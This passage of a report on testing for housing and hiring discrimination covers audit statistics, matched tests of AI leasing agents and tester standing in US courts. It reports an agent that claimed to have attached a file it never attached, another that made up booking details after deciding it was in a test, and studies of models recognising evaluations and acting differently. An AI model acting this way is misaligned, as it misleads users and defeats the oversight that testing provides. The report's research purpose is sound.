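Suppose there is no penalty, and σ is 1 for Black applicants and 1.5 for white ones. If researchers send résumés one point below the bar, only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities clear it, and such qualities are more common among white applicants. About 25 percent of white applicants and 16 percent of Black applicants get interviews. If the résumés are one point above the bar, only applicants with unusually bad hidden qualities miss it, and these are also more common among white applicants. Now 75 percent of white applicants and 84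 percent of Black applicants get interviews. So researchers could find discrimination against either group, or none, depending on how good they made the résumés.

Neumark's correction uses the fact that a better résumé makes less difference when hidden qualities vary more. In the example, raising the résumé by two points lifts the Black interview rate by 68 percentage points and the white rate by 50. Researchers who send résumés of varying quality can therefore estimate how much more the hidden qualities vary in one group than in the other, and then work out γ.

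The correction assumes that employers value a given qualification equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. If employers give less weight to Black applicants' degrees, researchers using the correction will mistake this for a difference in spread. They can partly check the assumption if they have data on several qualifications, because a difference in spread should weaken the effect of each one by the same proportion.

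Neumark tried the method on a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Better résumés raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, but for Black-sounding names only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent. The uncorrected gap in callbacks between the two groups was about 3 percentage points. Neumark's corrected estimates of the effect of discrimination ranged from 5 to 9 points, depending on which applicants and characteristics he included. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant. Still, the results give no sign that Heckman and Siegelman's problem created the gap, and the problem may have hidden part of it.

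Other job studies held up less well. *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. All 13 original estimates for jobs had shown discrimination, but only 6 still did after the correction. The evidence of discrimination against Turkish applicants in Belgium disappeared. For Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada, the estimated penalty was still large but had become too uncertain to count as evidence of discrimination, which is a weaker reason to doubt the original finding.

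The findings of all four housing studies held up after the correction. In the only American one, by Ewens, Tomlin and Wang, the gap in positive replies between Black and white renters was 9.0 percentage points before the correction and 9.2 after it. This makes some sense, because a landlord answering a first inquiry has less to guess about than an employer choosing whom to interview. Heckman and Siegelman's objection therefore gives fair housing groups a reason to vary their testers' incomes and jobs, but little reason to distrust paired tests of landlords in general.

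Another question is whether an employer who reacts to a difference in spread is breaking the law. Neumark knows of no legal writing that treats this as discrimination, and regards the effect as largely a product of how researchers choose their résumés. But Kline and Walters (2020) note in *Reasonable Doubt* that courts would probably object to an employer's use of racially distinctive names at any stage of hiring, even as a proxy for something else. Their view seems more natural for enforcement, since an employer who treats Black applicants as a different kind of risk is still sorting them by race.

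### From a market to one business

A net measure for a whole market is an average, and different markets can have the same average. A gap of 10 percentage points could mean that every landlord denies a tour to one Black renter in ten. It could also mean that one landlord in ten denies a tour to every Black renter and the others treat everyone fairly. A lawsuit against a randomly chosen landlord would be reasonable in the first market but usually mistaken in the second.

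Hiring discrimination seems to be concentrated in a minority of employers. Kline and Walters reanalyzed three experiments that had sent several applications to each job opening, and found that most openings showed little discrimination while a few showed a great deal. In an experiment by Nunley and colleagues with recent college graduates, employers called back 18.0 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 15.4 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Kline and Walters estimate that only about 17 percent of the employers discriminated against Black applicants, but that those who did discriminated heavily.

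This background information helps in judging an individual employer. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019), an earlier draft of the same work, gives a simple example. An employer gets two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and calls back only the two with white-sounding names. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of discrimination, because there are six ways to choose two applicants out of four, and an employer who ignored race would make this choice one time in six.

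However, in the Boston and Chicago experiment, 34 percent of the employers who called back exactly two applicants chose the two white ones, about twice as many as chance would produce. Kline and Walters also estimate that at most 56 percent of the employers with two callbacks were not discriminating. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these figures:

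(1/6 × 0.56) ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.27

So at least about 73 percent of the employers who called back only the two white applicants were discriminating. The same pattern can be stronger evidence in another market. In the experiment with college graduates, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85 percent of such employers were discriminating. But a simpler model that they fitted to the same data gives only 62 percent, so a regulator should not rely too heavily on either number.

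Sending more applications to each employer makes discrimination easier to detect. With ten applications per job, Kline and Walters calculate that a regulator could identify about 7.5 percent of discriminating employers while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. Among 1,000 employers, of whom 170 discriminate, the regulator would investigate about 13 of the 170 and fewer than two of the other 830. Its investigations would usually be justified, but it would miss more than 150 discriminators, so not being investigated would be almost no evidence that an employer treats applicants fairly.

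A conventional significance test can do much worse. With only four applications per job, the regulator would mostly be investigating innocent employers if it pursued every result significant at the 1 percent level. Innocent employers are so much more common that the 1 percent flagged by mistake would outnumber the discriminators that four applications can expose. So a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that an employer is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

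These calculations assume that the employer judges each application separately. The assumption would fail if the employer stopped reading after finding a good candidate, or noticed the experiment. Kline and Walters found no sign of either in a Mexico City study with eight applications per job, but they expect the assumption to fail if researchers send hundreds.

The calculations also concern single job openings, and a large company has many. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) gives an estimate and a range for each firm as a whole. One firm in the middle of its list has an estimate of 0.10, with a range from 0.04 to 0.17, and the next few firms have almost the same figures. Results like these can separate the worst firms from the best, but they can't show that the 40th firm discriminates more than the 45th.

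This problem is harder for a fair housing group testing a single leasing office, because the staff will notice a stream of similar visitors. If every pair that differs favors the white tester, five such pairs give an exact p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. If about a quarter of the pairs differ, as in the 100-pair example, the group would need to send around 23 pairs, or 46 testers, to get six that differ.

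Enforcement groups therefore rely less on counting and more on what happens in each test. Oh and Yinger note that even a single careful test can be compelling evidence in court. In one rental test from the 2012 study, an agent showed the white tester a one-bedroom and a two-bedroom apartment. Two hours later, the same office told the Hispanic tester that nothing was available. Other customers could have taken both apartments in the meantime, but an enforcement group can check this by sending another white tester that afternoon. If the agent offers her one of the same apartments, it is hard to believe that both had been taken. Some enforcement groups use teams of three testers, though the extra cost makes such teams rare in research.

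An AI leasing agent can answer hundreds of matched pairs in a day, so testers are no longer limited in how many they can run. But some of the differences between its replies will be random variation in the software.

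## Matched tests on an AI agent

A fair housing group can send an AI leasing agent the same message twice and change only the name at the bottom. Two live testers never match this closely, however well trained they are. As in a correspondence audit, the group can assign the names at random. It can also resend the pair as often as it likes and save the full text of the replies.

But a transcript shows only what the agent wrote, which may differ from what it did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint project in which the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes gave three AI models 12 office and personal tasks. One agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, but it had attached nothing. The evaluators caught this because they had a log of the agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other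 software. An outside tester has no such log, so if a leasing agent replies that it has booked her a Friday tour, she should check that a confirmation arrives.

When an agent can use tools, one tester can also spoil the other's test. If the first accepts the Friday tour, the slot may be gone when the second asks, and the test itself will have caused the difference in treatment. Testers can ask which times are free without accepting one, and the group can randomize who writes first, as the later national housing studies did.

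Some agents remember earlier conversations, so a second inquiry from the same account may get a reply that depends on the first. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping chatbot from a new account and cleared the chat history after every question. This makes the comparison clean, but if a company adjusts its replies to a customer's location, device or browsing history, a tester with a blank history will miss any discrimination that results. To find it, testers would have to build up two histories that differ in the relevant way, which is much slower than changing a name.

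The developer may also update the agent without telling anyone. If the group sent all its white-sounding names in March and all its Black-sounding names in April, the effect of an update in between could look like discrimination. Sending both halves of each pair at nearly the same time mostly solves this, because an update then affects both sets of names about equally.

Random variation is harder to avoid. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as its main model. When the researchers resubmitted an identical case, Haiku gave it a different score about two-thirds of the time. Even a model they ran on their own computer with its randomness setting at zero occasionally changed its answer.

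### How many conversations a test needs

Imagine a leasing agent that wrongly refuses 4 percent of all requests for a tour, at random and regardless of the renter's name. A pair of conversations differs if the agent refuses one renter and not the other, which can happen in two ways:

2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.077

So about 7.7 percent of pairs will differ with no discrimination at all. In half of those, the Black renter is the one who gets no tour. A group that ran only 20 pairs would have about a 54 percent chance of finding at least one such pair, and its two transcripts would look like strong evidence of discrimination.

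An agent that does discriminate might refuse 6 percent of Black renters and 2 percent of white ones. The chance that it refuses only the Black renter in a given pair is 0.06 × 0.98, or 5.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the fair agent. The discriminating agent is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as the fair one to produce such a pair, so a single pair is very weak evidence of discrimination.

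The group can resend the same two messages 20 times each in fresh sessions, instead of sending a third tester as a coordinator would with a human landlord. If the agent refuses the Black renter nearly every time and the white renter never, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But if the refusals are rare and scattered, the group needs many more conversations.

The number depends on the size of the gap and on how much risk of error the group will accept. The usual choices are a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For refusal rates of 6 and 2 percent, which average 4 percent, the standard formula gives the number of conversations per group:

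[1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 376

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The group would need 752 conversations in all. It could expect about 22 pairs in which the agent refused only the Black renter and about 7 in which it refused only the white one, a net difference of 4 percentage points.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Conversations per group |
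|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | 102 |
| 6% and 2% | 376 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,141 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,826 |

A group that runs 100 pairs and finds no gap has ruled out only a large one, so it can't tell the public that the agent is fair.

The formula treats every conversation as a separate draw, which is wrong if the agent always gives the same reply to the same message. Harvey and colleagues found that Amazon's chatbot did this, and they used many different prompts instead of repeating a few. A fair housing group should repeat some scripts and also use different ones. Repeats show how much the agent's replies to the same script vary, and different scripts show whether a gap extends beyond one wording.

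The computing can be very cheap. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 decisions from Haiku at about $2.20. But a live product may accept messages only through its own app or website, so testers may have to type them by hand. Sending many messages can also burden the business.

Proving a gap may also be only the start of a case. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the last step of a disparate-impact claim under US employment law, where the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory system would have served the employer about as well. Few plaintiffs can build such a system. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to the large model. The plaintiff would still need a sample of the company's training data, so a tester with only transcripts couldn't use this method.

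### Signaling a trait in text

A leasing agent that works by text can't see or hear the renter, so the tester has to put the trait into words. The most common signal is a name. A name is easy to change and appears in nearly every real inquiry, but readers infer more than race from it. When Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their study, the volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged Black-sounding names to be of lower social status in 56 percent of ratings, and white-sounding names in none. They took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings.

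An agent that offers fewer tours to Lakisha than to Emily may therefore be responding to presumed poverty as well as to race. This matters less to a fair housing group than to a scientist, since a landlord who turns people away because their Black-sounding names suggest poverty is still turning them away. But the group should describe its finding as a response to names, and use many names so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

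Dialect is a subtler signal than a name, and renters send it whether or not they give their name. But it is hard to change the dialect and nothing else. Harvey and colleagues examined a well-known set of tweets in African American English that paid workers had "translated" into standard American English. The workers also removed swear words, spelled out contractions and tidied the punctuation. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the original had more swear words than the translation, so a model that responds badly to the original may be responding to the swearing.

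Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules linguists have documented for each dialect. This method controls the wording much better, but no speaker of the dialect wrote the result. They accept that such a test shows bias against text in African American English but does not show bias against Black people.

When a renter writes "I have a Housing Choice Voucher," the agent doesn't have to infer that she has one, but the statement also implies a low income and extra paperwork for the landlord. The matched renter should use a sentence of similar length to say how she will pay the same rent, so that the messages don't also differ in length and subject. A gap between the agent's responses to the two renters would then show how it treats vouchers. Figures on who holds vouchers have to supply the link to race, as they did in the case against Harbor Group.

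### One live product and two laboratory studies

Three recent studies used such signals, but only Harvey and colleagues tested a product that customers were using. The product was Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, which answers shoppers' questions in the company's US app and on its website. The researchers took questions that Amazon had published as examples and produced versions in standard American English and five other dialects. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typos, which gave 720 prompts. They typed these into the app and marked each answer by hand.

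Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Much of the problem came from leaving out the word "is," a regular feature of African American English. When a question about a particular product included "is" ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108. When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed 25 times out of 36, or 69 percent, and searched for other jackets instead of answering. The finding is narrow, but specific enough for Amazon to know exactly what to fix.

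The researchers also built an imitation of Rufus, using another company's model and a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation matched the real chatbot more than 90 percent of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check for wrong answers, and they would have missed their main finding if they had tested only the imitation. A group that can't afford to test a landlord's actual agent should be similarly careful about testing a copy.

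AgentFairBench is a laboratory test. Morla and colleagues wrote 48 fictional cases of job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, and gave each case six names in turn, for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three of them Anthropic's. Despite the title, none of the models acted as an agent in the full sense, because each decision was a single reply and no tools ran.

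Their most useful result corrects their own earlier draft. In that draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each case with the gap between two runs of the same case. The first gap was 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. A housing group that compares six kinds of renter likewise has to measure chance variation across six identical renters, not two.

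After the correction, 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions showed a consistent ranking of the groups, all in hiring. In each, candidates with white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One model, Sonnet, advanced 50 percent of the candidates with white men's names and 65 percent of those with Black women's names. Morla and colleagues offer no explanation, and this is the result they would most expect a new study to overturn. Their caution seems right, because the effect was much smaller than the models' random variation and was measured on 24 invented candidates.

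Morla and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias worked on simple hiring prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail. A developer could therefore use such instructions to pass a laboratory test and still sell an agent that discriminates.

The third study looked at agents that represent people rather than serve them. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each of several groups and choose between two actions in an everyday situation. The researchers collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, such as an online booking form and a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose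 the formal one 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian characters.

The figure of 506 doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a situation produced no significant difference, their program could write and test another, up to three times. Four tries at the 5 percent level can produce a false alarm almost one time in five. Most of the cases are probably not false alarms, though. When the researchers reran 306 of them on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92 percent of the time.

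They then asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of cases and pick the one that more deserved review. The participants made 8,010 choices, and people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another found it realistic. A fair housing group should therefore have reviewers record plain facts, such as whether the agent offered a tour and for what day, instead of asking them whether a transcript "looks biased."

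### When an agent recognizes a test

A landlord who suspects that a visitor is a tester can show her every vacant apartment, then go back to discriminating after she leaves. AI models can also recognize tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

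How often models show signs of recognizing a test varies widely with the kind of test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real conversations with traditional tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and found these signs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the tests. In simulations of ordinary use, they were at most 2.6 times as common as in real conversations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models guessed they were in a test 15 to 55 percent of the time even when their instructions described real users, apparently because of how the prompts were written.

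At the low end, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5 percent of cases under every condition. That count relies on the models' written reasoning, so it would miss any recognition they didn't write down.

These results are fairly encouraging for civil rights testers, whose messages are meant to look like everyone else's. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test by its unrealistic surroundings and recognizing it by the task itself. A group that writes to a landlord's live agent doesn't have to simulate a leasing office, so the agent can recognize the test only from the group's messages.

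Unrealistic surroundings can lead an agent to recognize a test, which can make it look worse as well as better. The Singapore and Korean evaluators found that their agents rarely mentioned being in a simulation, and did so only in a task that involved booking flights on a website. In one run, the site wouldn't open. The agent wrote that this was a "demo/test environment," made up reservation details and started adding the flights to a calendar. A landlord who spots a tester behaves better than usual, but this agent probably behaved worse than it would have for a real traveler.

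A long session can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers asked AI characters a series of questions in one continuous conversation. A character designed to be skeptical remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios, and such remarks increased as the session went on. The researchers asked each character each question only once, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is a good reason to give every fictional renter a separate session with one ordinary request.

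Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed how safely it behaved, though the direction varied by model. It also cites work in which adding or deleting written remarks about a test barely changed the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model because it seemed to recognize the test. Adjusting the model's internal signals might help, but people outside the company usually can't do that.

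In a matched test, an agent's recognition that it is being tested does the most damage if it affects one half of the pair more than the other. If the agent treats both renters better because it recognizes a test, the gap between them shrinks and the group understates discrimination. But some names may themselves suggest a test. Many of the names in AgentFairBench, including Lakisha, Jamal, Emily and Greg, come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which is so well known that it was probably in the models' training data. A model that associates "Lakisha Washington" with studies of discrimination might favor her for that reason. This could explain why white men's names scored lowest, although Morla and colleagues didn't test the idea. Testers would do better to pick common names from local records than to borrow names from well-known studies.

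An agent without memory can't warn others about an earlier tester, as a landlord could. But the company that runs the agent can detect the testing, because it sees all the messages together and several hundred inquiries that differ only in the name are easy to find.

### Customers who send their own agents

Renters may also start using agents to make inquiries. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, argue that this could end much discrimination by sellers but also make it impossible to prove. In their example, a person buys a book on a sensitive subject through an agent, which shops from its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the book sent to a parcel locker. The seller can't charge her more based on her race or neighborhood because it has no information to infer them from.

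According to Mukherjee and Chang, the same anonymity also deprives plaintiffs of evidence. To prove intentional discrimination, a plaintiff usually has to point to a similar customer from another group whom the seller treated better. To prove disparate impact, she needs figures that show how a practice affects each group. Since the Supreme Court decided *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* in 2009, she has also had to state specific facts that make her claim plausible before she can demand the seller's records, and nobody has those facts if every customer is an anonymous agent.

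The first half of the argument requires nearly perfect anonymity. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that a device's technical details, payment data, a shipping address or links between sessions might reveal the customer. Anonymity is harder in renting, because a landlord will want a name, an income and a credit history before signing a lease. An agent could hide a renter's race when requesting a tour, but not for much longer. Landlords who want to discriminate might then wait until the application stage, where most testers have to stop. Paired tests of first inquiries would show less discrimination than before, partly because some discrimination had moved to a later stage.

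The second half is weaker because it leaves out testers. A fair housing group knows which traits it signaled and can compare the replies itself. If renters' agents reveal a neighborhood or a dialect, the group can send two agents that differ only in that detail. If they reveal nothing, the landlord cannot treat Black renters differently on purpose, so there is no intentional discrimination to prove.

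Disparate-impact claims against a clear rule would also survive, since plaintiffs can rely on public statistics, as Open Communities did. Mukherjee and Chang are right about effects that nobody suspects, because someone has to find those in a company's records of real customers, and records of anonymous agents would not show them.

A renter's agent may also be biased itself, since it has a good deal of information about her even if the landlord doesn't. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that assumes its Native American user prefers informal contact. It might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with fewer records if she later needs to complain. Testing the clinic or the plumber would not reveal the cause. Testers would have to give the same instructions to two renters' agents whose users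 differ in one trait, and compare what the agents do.

Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get such agents first, which would leave discrimination concentrated on everyone else. Fair housing groups would still have to send inquiries that people write themselves.

### A minimum record

The group's records should let a landlord's expert see exactly what the group did. They should start with the agent's version. Morla and colleagues reject entries to their public ranking that lack the model's full identifier, the access point or the date. But in August 2026 they could see only which tier of model they were using through their own connection, and the group may not be able to learn even that about a leasing agent. The group can at least save the product's name, its web address and any version number it displays. It can also send a few fixed questions at the start,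 middle and end of the test. If the answers suddenly change, the developer has probably updated the agent.

The record of each conversation needs a date and time, so that an expert can check whether the two halves of a pair ran close together. It also needs the full script, including the name, the account, the device, the location and any earlier messages. Small differences in setup can change the results considerably. The Singapore and Korean institutes ran the same six Singapore-designed tasks on the same models, but each built its own test environments. One model completed the tasks correctly and safely in 58 percent of runs in Singapore's version and 35 percent in Korea's.

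The group must keep all its runs, including those that crashed or looked odd. An earlier version of AgentFairBench reported a nearly significant difference in how often models asked for more information about different groups, with a p-value of 0.063. The difference came from a programming error that discarded all but the last of the repeated replies, and it disappeared when Morla and colleagues restored the missing data. They could find the error because they had saved every reply.

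Finally, the group should write down its stopping rule, meaning how many pairs it will run and what would make it stop early. If it checks the results after each fifth of the pairs and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, its risk of accusing a fair landlord rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. It can still check the results early if it uses a stricter threshold at each check.

Before it sends the first message, the group can publish a hash of the file so that it can later prove it didn't change the rule or the scripts. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Morla and colleagues published hashes of the test cases they keep secret. The developer can't work out the questions from the hash, but a judge can later check that the file matches it.

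## Who is injured when a tester is mistreated

A landlord tells a tester that he has nothing to rent, although two of his apartments are empty. A real renter would have lost a chance at a home, but the tester never wanted to rent, so it is harder to say what she lost. If she lost nothing, she can't sue in a US federal court, because standing requires a concrete injury of her own.

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a tester in this position had suffered such an injury. Fair housing groups still rely on the decision. But the Court has become much stricter about what counts as an injury, and anyone who sues over a test of an AI agent will have to meet the current standard.

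### Havens Realty v. Coleman

Havens Realty owned two adjoining apartment complexes in Henrico County, a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. Most tenants at Camelot Townhouses were white, while Colonial Court was integrated. On three days in March 1978, two employees of a local fair housing group, Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), asked Havens about apartments. According to their complaint, Havens told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no vacancies, and told Kent Willis, who was white, that it had some. Coleman asked again on July 6 and got the same answer, but Havens told another white tester that day that there were vacancies. A week later Paul Coles, a Black man who really was looking for an apartment, asked about Camelot. Havens told him that Camelot had no vacancies but Colonial Court did.

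All three sued with HOME in January 1979. Coles won at trial. The trial court had thrown out the other claims before hearing any evidence, partly because it thought testers and their employer had no standing. It had some precedent for this. McRae's law review note on the case, *Havens Realty Corp. v Coleman*, mentions a 1976 decision in which another federal court rejected a suit over racial steering by people who had not made a genuine effort to find housing.

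The Supreme Court relied on the wording of the Fair Housing Act. Section 804(d) forbids telling "any person," because of race or certain other traits, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, concluded that Congress had given everyone a legal right to truthful information about housing. The Act's ban on refusing to rent mentions a "bona fide offer," which a tester can't make, but Congress left that condition out of the ban on lying. So Coleman had suffered exactly the injury Congress wanted to prevent, even if she expected the lie and would never have taken the apartment. Brennan cited a 1958 case in which the Court let a Black man challenge segregation on Memphis buses, even though he might have boarded one only to bring a lawsuit.

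Willis had no such claim as a tester, because Havens had told him the truth. His visits were still essential evidence that Havens had lied to Coleman.

Both testers also claimed that steering had deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated community. The Court doubted that steering at two apartment complexes could affect everyone in an area of 269 square miles and about 390,000 people, but it let the testers try to show that they lived close enough to be affected.

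HOME also alleged an injury of its own. It counseled people looking for homes as well as investigating discrimination, and it said Havens's steering had made the counseling harder and drained its resources. The Court accepted this as an injury, though HOME would have to prove it at trial. A setback to HOME's general goal of open housing would not have been enough.

Coleman's victory did her little good. The Act then gave plaintiffs 180 days to sue. Coles's visit on July 13 fell within the limit and Coleman's on July 6 did not, so she had missed the deadline by a week at most, and she lost her claim as a tester. HOME's claim survived because it concerned a practice that had continued until Coles's visit. (The limit is now two years.)

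### Whether a broken law is an injury

Coleman's argument for standing has five steps:

1. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right not to hear, because of race, a false statement that a home is unavailable.
2. A person has this right whether or not she wants the home.
3. Havens made such a statement to Coleman.
4. Violating this right is enough to injure the person who holds it.
5. Havens caused the injury, and a court can remedy it with damages.

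The Act's text supports the view that testers have the right, and whether Havens lied was a question of evidence. Later cases have mainly challenged the claim that violating the right is itself an injury.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the credit bureau TransUnion warned that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, so it had put similar warnings in the files of thousands of law-abiding people. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 of them.

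In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of these people could sue for damages over the company's careless procedures. They were the ones whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses during the period covered by the suit. The other 6,332 also had misleading warnings in their files, and the Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in their cases too. But it compared their situation to that of someone insulted in a letter that the writer never sends and keeps in a desk drawer.

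The Court generally requires a plaintiff to show a concrete harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognized. Physical and financial harms qualify, and so do some intangible harms, such as damage to a reputation. Under this rule, Congress can let people sue over a harm that the courts used to ignore, but it can't turn something harmless into an injury by passing a law.

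That is awkward for Coleman, because Brennan had quoted an earlier statement that an injury may exist solely because a statute creates a legal right. The plaintiffs in *TransUnion* also complained that the company had sent them required information in the wrong format. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that the Court rejected this claim partly because the plaintiffs could not identify any later consequence, such as an error they had been unable to correct. A tester has the same difficulty, because she would have gone home and written her report whether or not the landlord lied.

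### The fair housing groups' reply

In 2023 Fair Housing Organizations and Testers, a coalition that included HOME, answered this objection in a brief to the Supreme Court. They argued that Coleman's injury was discrimination and the false information was only the means. A landlord who lies to a woman because she is Black treats her as inferior, and she suffers that indignity whether or not she wants the apartment.

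This reply fits the Court's opinions fairly well. In *TransUnion*, the majority cited discriminatory treatment as a harm that Congress may allow people to sue over. Amy Coney Barrett drew the same distinction in 2019, before she joined the Supreme Court. She rejected a suit over an incomplete debt collection letter, but wrote that the tester in *Havens* had "claimed the harm of being lied to because of her race."

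Testers have also described the harm in court. Carla Herbig, one of the people behind the brief, testified in a federal case against a landlord who had offered Black testers fewer apartments, higher rents or later move-in dates than white testers. She said she had felt nauseous and ashamed. Another tester feared that people would again judge him by his race. In 1992 an appeals court upheld damages of $2,000 for each tester.

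A paired tester often learns of the unequal treatment only after the coordinator has compared the reports, but the landlord, rather than the coordinator, seems to have caused the distress. If a tenant learns from a neighbor after five years that her landlord charged Black tenants more, her complaint is against the landlord, not the neighbor.

A better objection is that testers bring the injury on themselves. The coalition replied that testers have no special reason to expect discrimination. Coordinators usually don't tell them why they are testing a particular business, and most tests find nothing wrong. Two of the testers behind the brief had run more than 500 tests between them and filed fewer than 20 lawsuits. A 2013 investigation found that about a quarter of 117 rental companies treated deaf callers worse than hearing ones.

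These figures show that testers don't sue at every opportunity, but they only partly answer the objection. If a quarter of companies discriminate, a tester who calls ten of them can expect to meet discrimination more than once. The coalition's other, stronger reply is that when a restaurant refuses to serve a Black tester, the refusal is the owner's decision, not the tester's, and the owner would have made it whatever her reasons for coming in.

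### Laufer and the hotel websites

The coalition wrote its brief for a case about a different kind of tester. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, checked hotel websites from her home in Florida to see whether they gave the information about accessible rooms that a federal regulation requires. She sued hundreds of hotels, and most settled. The Coast Village Inn in Maine, which she had no plans to visit, contested the suit.

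Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether Laufer had standing, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement in *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023). After a court suspended one of her lawyers for dishonesty in other hotel cases, Laufer withdrew her pending suits. The justices then dismissed the case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, without deciding whether she had standing. They also erased the lower court's decision in her favor.

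Only Justice Clarence Thomas gave an opinion on whether Laufer had standing, and he thought she didn't. He wrote that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination but doesn't create a right to information. The Fair Housing Act does, so Havens had violated Coleman's own right. Even if the hotel regulation created a similar right, he reasoned, Laufer had no use for the information because she no longer intended to go to Maine.

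It is hard to see why having no plans to travel should count against Laufer if having no plans to rent didn't count against Coleman. Thomas's answer depends on what Congress wrote. He dissented in *TransUnion* because he thought violating a person's own legal right was enough to let her sue. A fair housing tester could therefore probably persuade Thomas by pointing to her right to information. She would have a better chance with the justices who joined the *TransUnion* majority if she pointed to the discrimination.

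The cases also differ in their facts. Havens lied to Coleman because she was Black, while Laufer read a page that was the same for everyone. The coalition argued that this difference doesn't matter, because the page gave other guests the information they needed to book a room and left disabled guests to guess. That is a reasonable account of discrimination under the disability law, but Laufer's case is harder than Coleman's. An AI leasing agent could present either problem. It might give a blind renter a worse answer than it gives a sighted renter, or give everyone the same answer and leave out what the blind renter needs.

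Thomas also objected to private citizens acting as law enforcement officers. Laufer sued over the inn's website. An official could have told the owner to correct it instead, and voters can hold officials responsible for how they use that discretion. The coalition replied that Congress pays private groups to test and that the Justice Department asks courts to award testers damages. This shows that the government welcomes testers' help, but not that any particular tester has been injured, which she must still show to sue for herself.

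### An organization's own injury

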